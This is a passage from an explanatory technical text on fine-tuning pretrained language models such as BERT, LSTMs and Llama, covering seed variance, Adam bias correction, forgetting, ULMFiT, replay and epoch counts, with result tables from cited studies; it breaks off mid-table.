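Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large with 50 seeds on each of four small datasets, with and without the correction. Without it, 48% of the runs on RTE were less than 55% accurate, where always guessing the most common label gives about 53%. With it, results varied much less on all four datasets. The correction also lowered the average training loss, so the bad runs had underfitted. On the full MNLI dataset, the correction made almost no difference to test accuracy, which was 87.0% without it and 86.9% with it.

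Later work on pretraining supports this account of why short runs do badly. In *Simplifying Adam*, Laing and Orvieto (2025) derive the same factor and interpret it as a hidden warm-up of the learning rate. They pretrained a language model with 160 million weights on 2.5 billion tokens, and with a proper warm-up and a well-chosen learning rate, it did equally well with and without the correction. Orvieto and Gower, in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025), also found that the difference disappears as training goes on. Laing and Orvieto recommend dropping the correction, which may be sensible in a long pretraining run, but a fine-tuning run of 39 steps ends while the factor is still far below 1.

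The correction doesn't prevent every failure. In *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, Du and Nguyen (2023) used corrected Adam but deliberately raised the learning rate to 0.00005 for BERT-large and 0.00003 for RoBERTa-large. In each group of 20 runs, 9 to 13 failed. Even with the published settings for each model, Zhang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 12 points for RoBERTa-large on RTE.

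### Training for longer

A run can also stop too early without failing outright. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on 1,000 MNLI training examples, using corrected Adam in all runs. After three epochs, or 96 steps with batches of 32, mean accuracy over 20 seeds was 52.2%, well above the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three labels. They then tried between 200 and 3,200 steps, chose the best number on validation data and ran 20 seeds again. Mean accuracy rose to 67.5%, and the standard deviation fell from 4.2 points to 1.1. Resetting some of the top layers to random weights gave most of the same gain in three epochs.

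The 15-point gain came from extra steps on the same 1,000 examples. Training on the full dataset gives about 87%, so most of the remaining gap of nearly 20 points probably comes from having fewer examples. The benefit of longer training depends on the task. On 1,000 sentences from film reviews, it raised accuracy only from 89.7% to 90.9%.

Mosbach and colleagues recommend using both fixes together, training with bias-corrected Adam for 20 epochs instead of three. The table compares this recipe with the default over 25 random seeds. CoLA scores are correlations multiplied by 100, and guessing scores 0.

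| Dataset and measure | Default: mean (standard deviation) | Default: best run | New recipe: mean (standard deviation) | New recipe: best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, accuracy | 50.9 (4.5) | 67.5 | 67.3 (2.7) | 71.1 |
| MRPC, F1 | 84.0 (3.9) | 91.2 | 90.3 (0.8) | 91.7 |
| CoLA, correlation | 45.6 (25.6) | 64.6 | 62.1 (1.8) | 65.3 |

Mean scores rose far more than the best scores did, so the new recipe mostly brings ordinary runs up to a level that lucky runs had already reached.

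Training for twenty epochs on 2,500 examples doesn't necessarily cause overfitting. Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned 450 models on RTE with various settings and found that accuracy on the development set didn't fall even when the training loss was as low as 0.00001. They concluded that overfitting isn't an issue in fine-tuning.

That conclusion is broader than the evidence, which comes from one dataset with 278 development examples. It is also based on accuracy, which can stay the same while the loss on new examples rises. The best models fit the training sentence pairs almost perfectly but still got more than a quarter of new pairs wrong. The experiment does show that stopping earlier wouldn't have made them more accurate.

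### What still varies between seeds

Dodge and colleagues measured how much runs differ because of two random choices, the starting weights of the classifier head and the order of the training examples. They used 25 seeds for each and ran all 625 combinations on each of the three smaller datasets. The head has only about 2,000 of the model's 340 million weights, but its starting weights affected the results about as much as the order of the data did. On RTE, the standard deviation was 6.9 points over all runs, 6.6 with the head's starting weights held constant, and 6.7 with the order held constant.

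Either source alone produces nearly the full variation. If the two simply added up, holding one constant would have reduced the standard deviation to about 4.9. Kim and colleagues found much the same in pretraining, where changing only the starting weights or only the data order gave about 90% of the standard deviation from changing both. Training seems to amplify small differences, whatever their origin. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) confirms, in experiments on image classifiers, an earlier finding that changing a single bit in the starting weights can be enough to produce this variation, though this depends on how long training lasts.

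Dodge and colleagues' figure of 6.9 points includes many failed runs because they used Adam without the correction. With the correction and longer training, Zhang and colleagues got 72.3% on RTE with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. When they repeated the seed experiment with corrected Adam, the head's starting weights still mattered about as much as the other sources of randomness.

Some of the remaining variation comes from the test set. Two equally good classifiers make different mistakes, so one will score higher on any small set of examples. Jordan separated this effect from real differences in quality by fine-tuning BERT-base, a smaller version of BERT, and BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC. For BERT-base, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but Jordan estimates that the standard deviation from real differences was only 0.21. Choosing the 15% of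 seeds that did best on the validation set improved the average test score by just 0.09 points. For BERT-large, the standard deviation was 2.24 points, or 2.08 from real differences alone. Its accuracy varied by more than 15 points between runs, which suggests that some of them went badly wrong.

Classifiers with similar scores can still give different answers. Du and Nguyen fine-tuned BERT-large on RTE for five epochs with corrected Adam. Accuracy averaged 71.3% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, which is two or three of their roughly 139 test examples. But two runs disagreed on average on 13.8% of the examples, or about 19. If all the runs were equally good and made their mistakes independently, this much disagreement would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, more than the 1.8 observed, so the runs may not have differed in overall quality at all. For the film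 website, the labels of many individual reviews would still depend on the seed.

### Seeds in newer work

Failed runs probably still occur in recent experiments. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.07 points on QQP, which has over 360,000 question pairs, but 18.2 points on one version of RTE, where mean accuracy was 69.6%. Two runs stuck near 47% and three successful runs near 84.5% would give a mean and standard deviation close to those for RTE. Mean accuracy on another version of RTE was 84.0%, which makes this explanation more likely.

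There is less evidence about much larger models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because repeating the training is expensive. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) is a recent exception. It describes fine-tuning a Qwen model with 36 billion weights to reason in Greek, using 59,107 examples and LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small sets of added ones. Three runs that differed only in their seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4.

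The low run scored about 20 points worse than the other two on logic questions. It left out the final line that the prompt asked for in 41% of its answers, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. The model had still learned a good deal, so this wasn't a failed run in the strict sense. It also trained on far more examples than the models in the BERT experiments on small datasets, and one epoch took over 1,800 steps, so the explanations that fit those experiments may not apply.

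Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the low score as an occasional failure, though three runs are too few to show how often it happens. Their estimate of the standard deviation is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. If the true value is 4.4, they would need about 40 runs of each recipe to detect a difference of 3.2 points reliably.

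## Forgetting and overfitting when a pretrained model is fine-tuned

Suppose the film website's next fine-tuning run works. The training loss falls almost to zero, and the classifier gets 33 of the 40 validation reviews right. But gradient descent has changed weights that pretraining had set, which may have caused some catastrophic forgetting.

Mosbach and colleagues define forgetting as a network losing the ability to do one task after it is trained on another. BERT is first trained to predict hidden words, so they measure forgetting by its perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss per word. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as one choosing among ten equally likely words. If fine-tuning raises the perplexity to 1,000, the model has lost most of its ability to predict words.

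To detect overfitting on the new task, the website needs labelled reviews that it kept out of training and a differently fitted model to compare with. It can detect forgetting with only some unlabelled text and a copy of the original model.

Forgetting and overfitting can each occur without the other. If the website freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a classifier head, the model can't forget anything, but the head can still overfit the 160 training reviews. Fine-tuning could also ruin the model's word predictions without causing it to mislabel any new reviews.

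Forgetting can also cause overfitting. Suppose pretraining has given "gripping" and "riveting" similar internal states, and only "gripping" occurs in the training reviews. A classifier that learns to treat "gripping" as praise will then treat "riveting" the same way. If fine-tuning changes the weights so much that these states are no longer similar, the classifier still fits every training review but does worse on new ones. Keeping the weights closer to their pretrained values would then help.

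### When transfer seemed to need similar tasks

In 2016, the evidence suggested that fine-tuning a text model helped only if its earlier task closely resembled the new one. In *How Transferable are Neural Networks in NLP Applications?*, Mou, Meng and colleagues (2016) trained networks on a large labelled dataset and then on a small one, using an LSTM for single sentences and a convolutional network for sentence pairs. The table gives accuracy on the small dataset, with a new random output layer in every case.

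| Large dataset | Small dataset | No transfer | Transfer, then fine-tuning | Transfer, frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: positive or negative | Film reviews: positive or negative | 75.1% | 81.4% | 78.8% |
| Film reviews: positive or negative | Questions: one of six types | 90.8% | 90.4% | 55.6% |
| Sentence pairs: entailment | Sentence pairs: entailment | 70.9% | 76.3% | 70.0% |
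| Sentence pairs: entailment | Sentence pairs: same meaning | 69.0% | 68.8% | 66.4% |

Transfer raised accuracy by five or six points when both datasets had the same task, but not when the tasks differed. The results with frozen weights help to explain why. On the sentence pairs in the last row, the frozen network did about as well as always guessing the more common label, which gives 66.5%, so what it had learned about entailment did not help it recognise paraphrases. Only the word embeddings carried over to a different task, and transferring them alone raised accuracy on the questions to as much as 93.2%.

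Mou and colleagues also tested a suggestion that a high learning rate damages transferred weights. On the two pairs of matching tasks, a high rate reached its best accuracy early and a low rate took up to 100 epochs, but the best accuracies were comparable. This is evidence against harm to the new task, but it doesn't rule out forgetting, which would lower accuracy on the old one.

In 2018, Howard and Ruder argued that fine-tuning was a sound method, and that language models overfitted small datasets and forgot what they had learned because researchers fine-tuned them too crudely. They also changed the pretraining task. The networks in the 2016 experiments had been pretrained on labelled data, and a network can learn to distinguish praise from criticism without learning to distinguish questions about places from questions about numbers. Howard and Ruder instead started from a language model,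 which is trained to predict every kind of word.

### How ULMFiT works

Howard and Ruder's method, ULMFiT (short for Universal Language Model Fine-tuning), has three stages:

1. Pretrain a three-layer LSTM to predict the next word in 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words in all.
2. Continue the word-prediction training on texts from the target task, ignoring their labels.
3. Add two new layers on top and train the result as a classifier on the labelled examples.

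"Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification" describes the third stage of its method, fine-tuning the classifier on the target task, as the most delicate. According to the paper, training too aggressively would erase what the language model had learned, while training too cautiously would be slow and end in overfitting. The method uses three techniques to avoid both problems.

One is to give each layer its own learning rate. Lower layers tend to hold more general information about language, so they should change less. Howard and Ruder set the rate for the top layer and divide by 2.6 for each layer below it. If the new layers train at 0.01, the three LSTM layers beneath them get

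0.01 / 2.6 ≈ 0.0038

0.0038 / 2.6 ≈ 0.0015

0.0015 / 2.6 ≈ 0.0006

The lowest of the three therefore learns about 18 times more slowly than the new layers.

Another technique varies the learning rate over time. The rate rises for the first tenth of the steps and falls for the rest, according to

learning rate = highest rate × (1 + 31*p*) / 32

where *p* climbs from 0 to 1 and then returns to 0. With the editor's 200 reviews, batches of 64 and 50 epochs, training takes 200 steps. The rate starts at about 0.0003, reaches 0.01 at step 20, is down to about 0.005 at step 110 and ends where it began. The quick rise is meant to bring the weights into a suitable range, and the long decline lets training refine them. BERT's default recipe later used the same shape with a far lower peak.

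The remaining technique, gradual unfreezing, trains only the last layer for the first epoch. It then unfreezes one more layer per epoch, from the top down, until all layers are training. The upper layers have already learned something about the task by the time the lower ones start to change.

### What the techniques contributed

Howard and Ruder trained the classifier with different combinations of the techniques to find out how much each one mattered. The table gives error rates on held-out examples.

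| Method | IMDb error | TREC-6 error |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 9.93% | 13.36% |
| Last layer only | 6.49% | 16.09% |
| Plain fine-tuning of all layers | 6.87% | 6.86% |
| Plain fine-tuning with per-layer rates | 5.57% | 6.21% |
| Gradual unfreezing only | 6.37% | 6.86% |
| Gradual unfreezing with per-layer rates | 5.39% | 5.86% |
| Gradual unfreezing with the rising and falling rate | 5.04% | 6.02% |
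| All three techniques | 5.00% | 5.69% |

These runs used 90% of each training set, about 22,500 reviews or 4,900 questions, so they don't show how well the techniques work with only 200 labelled examples. ULMFiT's better-known result with 100 examples comes from a separate experiment.

Most of the improvement over training from scratch came with plain fine-tuning. It accounts for 62% of the total gain on IMDb and 85% on TREC-6. The TREC-6 figure is hard to square with the belief that transfer requires similar tasks, because question types are exactly where Mou and colleagues had found no benefit. Plain fine-tuning of a language model nearly halved the error there, which suggests that the choice of earlier task mattered more than the three techniques. (The language model had already been through ULMFiT's second stage, though, and that stage used two of them.)

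On IMDb, the full method cut the error of plain fine-tuning by 1.87 points, or about 47 of the 2,500 held-out reviews, which is unlikely to be due to chance. On TREC-6, the difference was 1.17 points, or about six of 550 questions, which could easily be due to chance. Skipping the second stage raised the IMDb error to 6.99%, so training on unlabelled reviews reduced the error there about as much as the three techniques together.

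Training only the last layer makes forgetting impossible because the pretrained layers stay frozen. But Howard and Ruder found that it gave the worst result on TREC-6, a question-classification dataset, worse than training from scratch, and never brought the training error down to zero. The model underfitted because the frozen layers didn't supply what the task needed, so some of the pretrained weights have to change for it to learn to classify questions.

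It is also unclear whether the per-layer learning rates work by protecting the lower layers. Plain fine-tuning used a rate of 0.001 for every layer, while the runs with per-layer rates used 0.01 for the top layer and lower rates below it. If the new layers count as the top, only the lowest LSTM layer had a lower rate than in plain fine-tuning, and the other LSTM layers had higher ones. The higher rates in the upper layers could explain part of the gain.

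Howard and Ruder's main evidence for forgetting is how the error changed during training. With plain fine-tuning on IMDb, the error on held-out reviews was lowest after the first epoch and then rose. With their full method, it stayed level or fell until late in training. They attribute the rise to both overfitting and the loss of pretrained knowledge. The curves support overfitting, since stopping earlier would have given a better classifier. Establishing forgetting would also require testing whether the model could still predict words.

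### Restoring and resetting layers

Mosbach and colleagues ran that test on BERT-large in 2020. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text for three failed and three successful runs on RTE. The failed models had become much worse at predicting words. The researchers then restored the pretrained weights from the top layer down and measured perplexity again. Restoring about 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to recover the original ability, so the damage was confined to the upper part of the network.

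The successful models also showed some forgetting in their top layers, though their perplexity rose much less. The failed models hadn't learned RTE at all, so learning it can't have caused their forgetting. Mosbach and colleagues therefore see forgetting as a result of the failure, not its cause. They add that it is unclear why a fine-tuned classifier would need to keep predicting hidden words.

This explains failed runs, but it doesn't show whether a successful classifier would be better if it had forgotten less. Zhang and colleagues came closer to an answer by resetting some of BERT-large's pretrained weights to random values before fine-tuning. They reset the top one to six layers, choosing the number on validation data, along with a small layer that prepares the input for the head. All runs used Adam with bias correction, and the table gives mean test scores over 20 seeds.

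| Dataset | 3 epochs, layers kept | 3 epochs, layers reset | Longer training, layers kept | Longer training, layers reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 69.5 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 73.1 |
| QNLI, 1,000 examples | 78.6 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 82.1 |
| MNLI, 1,000 examples | 52.2 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 68.8 |
| CoLA, 1,000 examples | 45.9 | 47.6 | 48.8 | 48.4 |

With three epochs of fine-tuning, first erasing what the top layers had learned improved every score. The researchers think these layers had specialised in predicting hidden words, which made them a poor starting point for other tasks. With longer training, models that hadn't been reset mostly caught up, presumably because they had time to undo that specialisation. Resetting too many layers made results worse again, so the lower layers held something the new task needed.

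Zhang and colleagues also tried methods for preventing forgetting. One pulls each weight back towards its pretrained value throughout training. The RTE score was 69.6 with this method and 69.5 without it. Another, Mixout, replaces a random share of the weights with their pretrained values at every step, and its effect varied from dataset to dataset. The effect of ULMFiT's per-layer learning rates also varied. They raised the MRPC score from 90.8 to 91.3. Earlier papers had reported larger benefits for several of these methods, but their experiments used Adam without bias correction, and the methods may mainly have been compensating for the missing correction.

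When BERT is fine-tuned on small datasets, forgetting in the top layers seems to do little harm, and preventing it barely improves results. The pretrained knowledge retained in the lower layers matters more.

### How a random head can distort pretrained layers

The classifier head starts with random weights, which can push the layers below it in the wrong direction during fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) examines this problem. The features in the title are numbers inside the network that each respond to some property of the input, such as the amount of praise in a review.

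Take a network with a single feature, which equals the number of words of praise times a pretrained weight of 1. A favourable review with three such words has a feature value of 3. Suppose the head happens to start with a weight of −0.2. The total is then −0.6, and the sigmoid turns it into a probability of 0.35 that the review is favourable. By the rule for gradient descent, the two gradients are

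gradient for the head's weight = (0.35 − 1) × 3 ≈ −1.94

gradient for the pretrained weight = (0.35 − 1) × (−0.2) × 3 ≈ 0.39

With a learning rate of 0.1, the head's weight rises from −0.2 to about −0.01, which is the right direction. But the pretrained weight falls from 1 to 0.96. While the head's weight is negative, praise counts against a positive label, so the network can also reduce its loss by detecting less praise. If the head's weight had started positive, the same review would have strengthened the feature.

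Fine-tuning mostly changes the features that the training examples use, and the head then adapts to the changed features. Inputs unlike the training examples use features that have changed less, so the head does not match them. Kumar and colleagues prove, for a simplified network with two linear layers, that fine-tuning from a random head leads to high error on such inputs.

Kumar and colleagues' remedy is to train the head while the pretrained layers are frozen, then fine-tune the whole model. In their tests on ten image datasets that differed from the training data, average accuracy was 59.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, 66.2% with only the head trained, and 68.9% with both steps. On new images of the same kind as the training data, the two-step method averaged 85.7%, only about one point better than ordinary fine-tuning.

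Gradual unfreezing in ULMFiT also trains the top of the network first, and on its own it gave similarly small gains on data like the training set. The film website could expect little benefit on ordinary film reviews. It might see more on another kind of text, such as video game reviews, though the evidence from images may not carry over to text.

### Mixing general text into fine-tuning

The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes data from the earlier task into the new training. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can also help with the new task. Most researchers expect it to preserve old abilities but make the model somewhat worse at the new one.

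They pretrained models with 150 million weights on C4, a filtered web text dataset, and then fine-tuned them on four million tokens of mathematics (FineMath), computer code (StarCoder) or instructions with answers (Flan). During fine-tuning, they kept all the steps on the target data and mixed in steps on fresh web text, shortening pretraining by the same number of steps to keep the total at about four billion tokens. They scored each model only by its loss on new text from the target field, so general ability counted only if it lowered that loss.

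Some replay worked better than none in all three fields. Kotha and Liang report that ordinary fine-tuning would need 1.87 times as much target data to reach the same loss for Flan, 1.49 times as much for FineMath and 1.09 times as much for StarCoder. C4's filters remove code, so StarCoder is the furthest of the three from the general text, and it also tolerated the least replay.

Kotha and Liang offer overfitting as one explanation for why training on less relevant text helps, and they illustrate it with a small regression model. The task is to predict a number from 400 inputs, each with its own weight. Pretraining uses plenty of data to find one set of 400 weights. The target task has slightly different weights, and fine-tuning must learn the differences from a limited number of noisy examples. With fewer than 400 examples, many sets of differences fit perfectly, and fine-tuning picks the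 smallest.

The noise can make this fit worse than no fine-tuning. If pretraining finds its weights exactly, the standard formula for such a fit gives

expected squared error = 40 × (1 − *n*/400) + *n* / (399 − *n*)

for *n* examples, where 40 is the error before fine-tuning. The left-hand term is what the model has yet to learn, and the right-hand term is the damage from fitting noise. With 200 examples the error falls to 21. With 390 it rises to 44, higher than before fine-tuning. This is the peak of double descent.

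Adding pretraining examples to the fine-tuning data, known as replay, reduces this overfitting because the fit follows the noise less closely. In the regression model, a penalty on large changes works better than replay. In the language models, weight decay made little difference and did worse than replay, so the regression model is an incomplete analogy. Kotha and Liang also noticed a brief jump in the training loss when fine-tuning began. Replay might help by making the change of data less abrupt or by allowing more steps to recover. They present both explanations as hypotheses.

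Replay helped most when the target data was absent from pretraining. When the researchers moved 75% of that data into pretraining, replay no longer improved the result. Replay also helped larger pretrained models. When the researchers fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to navigate websites, mixing in general instructions raised its accuracy by up to 4.5 points from 32.9%. With 200 million tokens of Basque text, replay raised accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by up to two points.

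All of these experiments use more data than the editor has. If the editor's 200 reviews average 300 tokens each, they total 60,000 tokens, less than a sixtieth of the smallest target set.

### Repeated passes over the same examples

With a small dataset, one must choose between training for few steps and repeating the data many times. Training BERT-large on RTE for 20 epochs did no visible harm. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) studied the same choice in newer models in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model and a Llama 3.1 model, each with eight billion weights, on four business tasks with 5,000 examples each. They did separate runs of one, two, four and eight epochs and scored each resulting model in three ways.

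| Measure | What happened from two epochs to eight |
|---|---|
| Loss on new examples | Rose in every case, by 40–120% on the harder tasks |
| Quality of answers, according to each task's automatic judge | Held steady or improved |
| IFEval, a test of following general instructions | Fell in about half the cases, sometimes steeply |

By the first measure, the models overfitted after about two epochs. By the second, they didn't overfit at all.

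Both results can be right because loss depends on confidence. Suppose the film website's classifier labels 32 of the 40 validation reviews correctly after two epochs. It gives the right label a probability of 0.8 on those 32 and 0.3 on the other eight, for an average loss of 0.42. After eight epochs it makes the same eight mistakes, but the right label's probability is now 0.99 on the 32 and 0.01 on the eight. The average loss has more than doubled to 0.93, but accuracy is still 80%.

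Whether this counts as overfitting depends on how the website uses the probabilities. The later classifier is no worse if the website only publishes the more likely label. But it is much less useful if the website sends reviews with uncertain labels to the editor, because it now assigns probabilities close to 1 to its wrong labels.

The gap between the measures can be even wider for generated text, because the loss depends on the probability of one reference answer, while a judge may accept many. But the judges in these experiments weren't fully independent. O'Neill and colleagues built the training examples by having a model revise its answers until they passed the same evaluation, so a model that imitates those examples closely will tend to score well. The loss is still useful for choosing the learning rate and batch size. Among models trained for one epoch with different values of these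 settings, those with lower loss generally scored better with the judge.

The fall on IFEval is a form of forgetting. In the worst case, a Qwen model fine-tuned on customer support scored 0.78 before fine-tuning, 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. Training on one task also lowered scores on the other three. LoRA caused about as much forgetting as full fine-tuning, so freezing the original weights doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its old behaviour.

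The learning rate seems to matter as well as repetition. In one extra run of eight epochs, O'Neill and colleagues kept the rate constant instead of letting it decline. With the constant rate, the loss on new examples was almost the same (0.13 instead of 0.14), but the IFEval score was 0.15 instead of 0.39. One run is weak evidence, but the result fits Howard and Ruder's advice to lower the rate for most of training.

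Training on new examples worked better than repeating old ones. For the same number of steps, using 10,000 different examples instead of repeated passes over 5,000 lowered the loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. But even with 10,000 or 15,000 examples, training for four epochs gave a higher loss than training for one or two, whichever was better.

The safe number of passes over the data depends on the model, the data and the learning rate, so two epochs isn't a general limit. In some of Kotha and Liang's runs, which put the target data at the end of a single long training schedule, small models could repeat that data 32 times before the loss on new text rose. A practitioner has to find the safe number on a validation set, using the measure that matters for the task.

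### When more examples make answers worse

A model can also get worse without seeing any example twice. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five Llama models for one epoch to answer factual questions from memory. Accuracy improved as the number of training examples grew from 60 to 240. Beyond that it usually fell, and some models scored up to 14 points lower with 1,920 examples than with 240.

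The size of the drop depended on whether the model already knew the facts in the training set. The researchers first prompted each pretrained model many times to complete every fact, then sorted the facts into five levels of familiarity by how often the model got them right. The table gives results for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with accuracy averaged over test questions from all five levels.

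| How often the pretrained model knew the training facts | 240 examples | 1,920 examples | 1,920 examples, then 20% of weights restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.3% | 45.0% | 54.8% |
| Up to 25% of the time | 58.0% | 52.4% | 58.3% |
| 25–50% | 59.3% | 58.8% | 62.2% |
| 50–75% | 59.1% | 57.7% | 58.9% |
| Over 75% | 54.0% | 55.2% | 58.7% |

Training on unfamiliar facts reduced performance the most, by ten points. For the most familiar facts, the larger training set gave slightly better results in these runs, although Ye and colleagues describe 240 examples as best for every kind of training data.

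The last column shows the effect of restoring the pretrained values of the 20% of weights that had changed most, relative to their original size. Accuracy rose in every row, by nearly ten points in the first. Restoring 60% of the weights left the model unable to answer at all, so some of the changes were essential.

Forgetting is a better explanation for this than ordinary overfitting. Restoring the weights also improved accuracy on the training questions, so the discarded changes hadn't helped the model fit its training data. The task is to recall facts from pretraining, and weight changes that disturb those facts directly lower the score.

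Forgetting should also hurt performance on arithmetic word problems more than on most tasks. When Ye and colleagues restored 10% of the weights to their pretrained values in models fine-tuned for other tasks, accuracy on these problems rose from 57.7% to 59.6%, while scores for news summaries hardly changed.

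## What pretraining on unlabelled text supplies

There are three main explanations of what pretrained weights provide that a few hundred labelled examples can't. Each leads to a different expectation for the film website, which has 200 labelled reviews and roughly a hundred thousand unlabelled ones.

| Explanation | What pretraining does | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Puts the weights where training leads to better solutions | Of two networks that fit the labelled reviews equally well, the pretrained one does better on new reviews |
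| Features | Gives the model internal numbers that already track the label | A simple classifier on top of the frozen model does well, provided the unlabelled text resembles the reviews |
| Few directions | Leaves few ways in which the weights still have to change | Fine-tuning works even if it can adjust only a few numbers |

More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, if a model already tracks how favourable a review is, training starts from a good place and has little left to change. But the explanations require different kinds of text. A model can learn to track sentiment only from text in which people express opinions, whereas almost any text might provide a starting point that makes training easier.

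### Where training starts

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010), in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, distinguished two ways that starting from pretrained weights could help. It might let gradient descent reach a lower training loss, which they call an optimisation effect. Or it might act as regularisation, leading to weights that fit the labelled examples no better, or even worse, but make fewer mistakes on new ones.

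Erhan and his co-workers tested the effects of pretraining on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, using plain networks and up to 400 random seeds per setup. During pretraining, the networks learned without labels to reconstruct images from corrupted copies, one layer at a time. Pretraining lowered the training loss for networks with one hidden layer. For deeper ones it generally didn't, and large pretrained networks fitted the training images worse than networks trained from scratch. But at any given training loss, the pretrained networks had a lower loss on new images. They concluded that pretraining works mainly as regularisation. Pretraining also made very small networks worse, as one would expect if it restricts networks already short of capacity.

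The benefit of pretraining depended mostly on the particular combination of weights it produced, rather than on their range of sizes. To test this, the researchers pretrained a network, recorded the distribution of weights in each layer, and drew new random weights from the same distributions. For networks with two hidden layers, the test error was 1.77% with ordinary random weights, 1.69% with the redrawn ones and 1.37% with the pretrained ones.

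Ordinary regularisation matters less as labelled data becomes plentiful. Erhan and colleagues also trained networks on 10 million distorted digits and found that the best amount of weight decay was zero. Pretraining still helped, and it now lowered training error too, which is an optimisation effect. They argue that early training largely determines which region of possible weights a network ends up in, and that later examples rarely move it out. These results come from a single seed.

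By 2013, better random starting weights and better optimisers had made pretraining unnecessary for the best results on many tasks. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) reviews experiments that used these newer techniques and finds that pretraining still helped optimisation and generalisation.

An optimisation effect is hard to see on a small dataset because, as *Representation Learning* (2012) points out, the top two layers of a deep network can overfit the training set whether or not the lower layers compute anything useful. A network trained from scratch on the website's 160 training reviews already labels all of them correctly. Pretraining can hardly improve on that, so its benefit must come from a different fit to the same reviews.

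### A single unit that tracks sentiment

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) give a clear example of a feature that matches a label. They trained an LSTM variant for about a month, without sentiment labels, to predict the next byte (roughly the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then froze the model and trained a linear classifier on the 4,096 numbers in its internal state.

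This classifier was 92.88% accurate on IMDb. When the researchers looked at its weights, they found that one of the 4,096 numbers followed sentiment closely. A classifier that used only this number, calling a review favourable when the number was above a threshold, was 92.30% accurate, 0.58 points lower than the classifier that used all 4,096.

Tracking sentiment probably helps the model predict text. A reviewer who has complained for two sentences is more likely to write "disappointed" next than "delighted". The model also uses this number to generate text. When Radford and colleagues fixed it at a positive value, the model generated positive reviews. A negative value produced negative reviews, though some of these also contained positive sentences.

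A feature like this greatly reduces the number of labels needed. A rare word such as "Tuesday" provides evidence only in the few reviews that contain it, but the sentiment unit has a value for every review. Suppose the other 4,095 numbers are unrelated to sentiment and each splits the reviews at random, like a coin toss. Each then has about a 0.0004 chance of matching at least 18 of 20 labels, in one direction or the other. One or two of the 4,095 would match that well by luck, and the website might pick the wrong one. With 200 labelled reviews, the chance that any of them matches at least 180 labels is practically zero.

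With very few labels, the researchers got the best results from a regularisation penalty that pushes most of the classifier's weights to exactly zero. This is consistent with the explanation above, since such a penalty works well when most inputs are irrelevant.

They had chosen pretraining text to resemble the task, and the advantage shrank on other tasks. The model was 75.0% accurate on MRPC, where always giving the more common label scores 68%, and it did poorly at judging how closely the meanings of image captions were related. More labels also added little on Yelp business reviews, where a roughly 10,000-fold increase in labelled examples raised accuracy by little more than one percentage point. With all 598,000 examples, the model reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier based on words and short phrases. The frozen features captured general sentiment but probably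 missed things specific to businesses, such as hospitality and location.

### ULMFiT with and without Wikipedia

Howard and Ruder measured how much ULMFiT gained from its first stage, pretraining on Wikipedia. The table gives error rates on held-out examples after training on full-sized training sets. The first row is for a classifier trained from scratch and comes from a separate comparison in the same paper.

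| Method | IMDb | TREC-6 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 9.93% | 13.36% | 6.81% |
| ULMFiT without pretraining | 5.63% | 10.67% | 5.52% |
| ULMFiT with pretraining | 5.00% | 5.69% | 5.38% |

Pretraining on Wikipedia nearly halved the error rate on TREC-6, a difference of about 27 of the 550 held-out questions. The difference was about 16 of 2,500 reviews on IMDb and about 17 of 12,000 articles on AG News, and either of these could be due to chance.

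The version without pretraining was probably still trained to predict words in the task's own text, which is ULMFiT's second stage. Howard and Ruder don't say so, but that version's IMDb error was 5.63%, lower than the 6.99% they got with Wikipedia pretraining and no second stage. If it was trained this way, training on the task's own text accounts for about 87% of the improvement over training from scratch on IMDb and 90% on AG News, but only 35% on TREC-6.

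The amount of text in each dataset may explain the difference. IMDb reviews average 235 words, according to *Distilling BERT into Simple Neural Networks with Unlabeled Transfer Data* (Mukherjee and Hassan Awadallah, 2019), so the 25,000 training reviews contain nearly six million words. The TREC-6 questions contain about 55,000. At the same average length as IMDb reviews, the website's 200 labelled reviews would contain 47,000 words, close to the TREC-6 total. Its unlabelled reviews would bring that to over 23 million, and pretraining on Wikipedia might then add little.

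### BERT at chance on film reviews

In a study mainly about training small models to imitate BERT, Mukherjee and Hassan Awadallah fine-tuned BERT-large on 100 labelled examples per class. On AG News and DBpedia (Wikipedia texts on 14 topics), the model did about as well as it did with 500 per class. On IMDb and a set of Amazon electronics reviews, it was only 50% accurate, the same as guessing.

They then continued BERT's pretraining on the text of each review dataset and fine-tuned it again.

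| Pretraining | Labelled examples per class | IMDb accuracy | Electronics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
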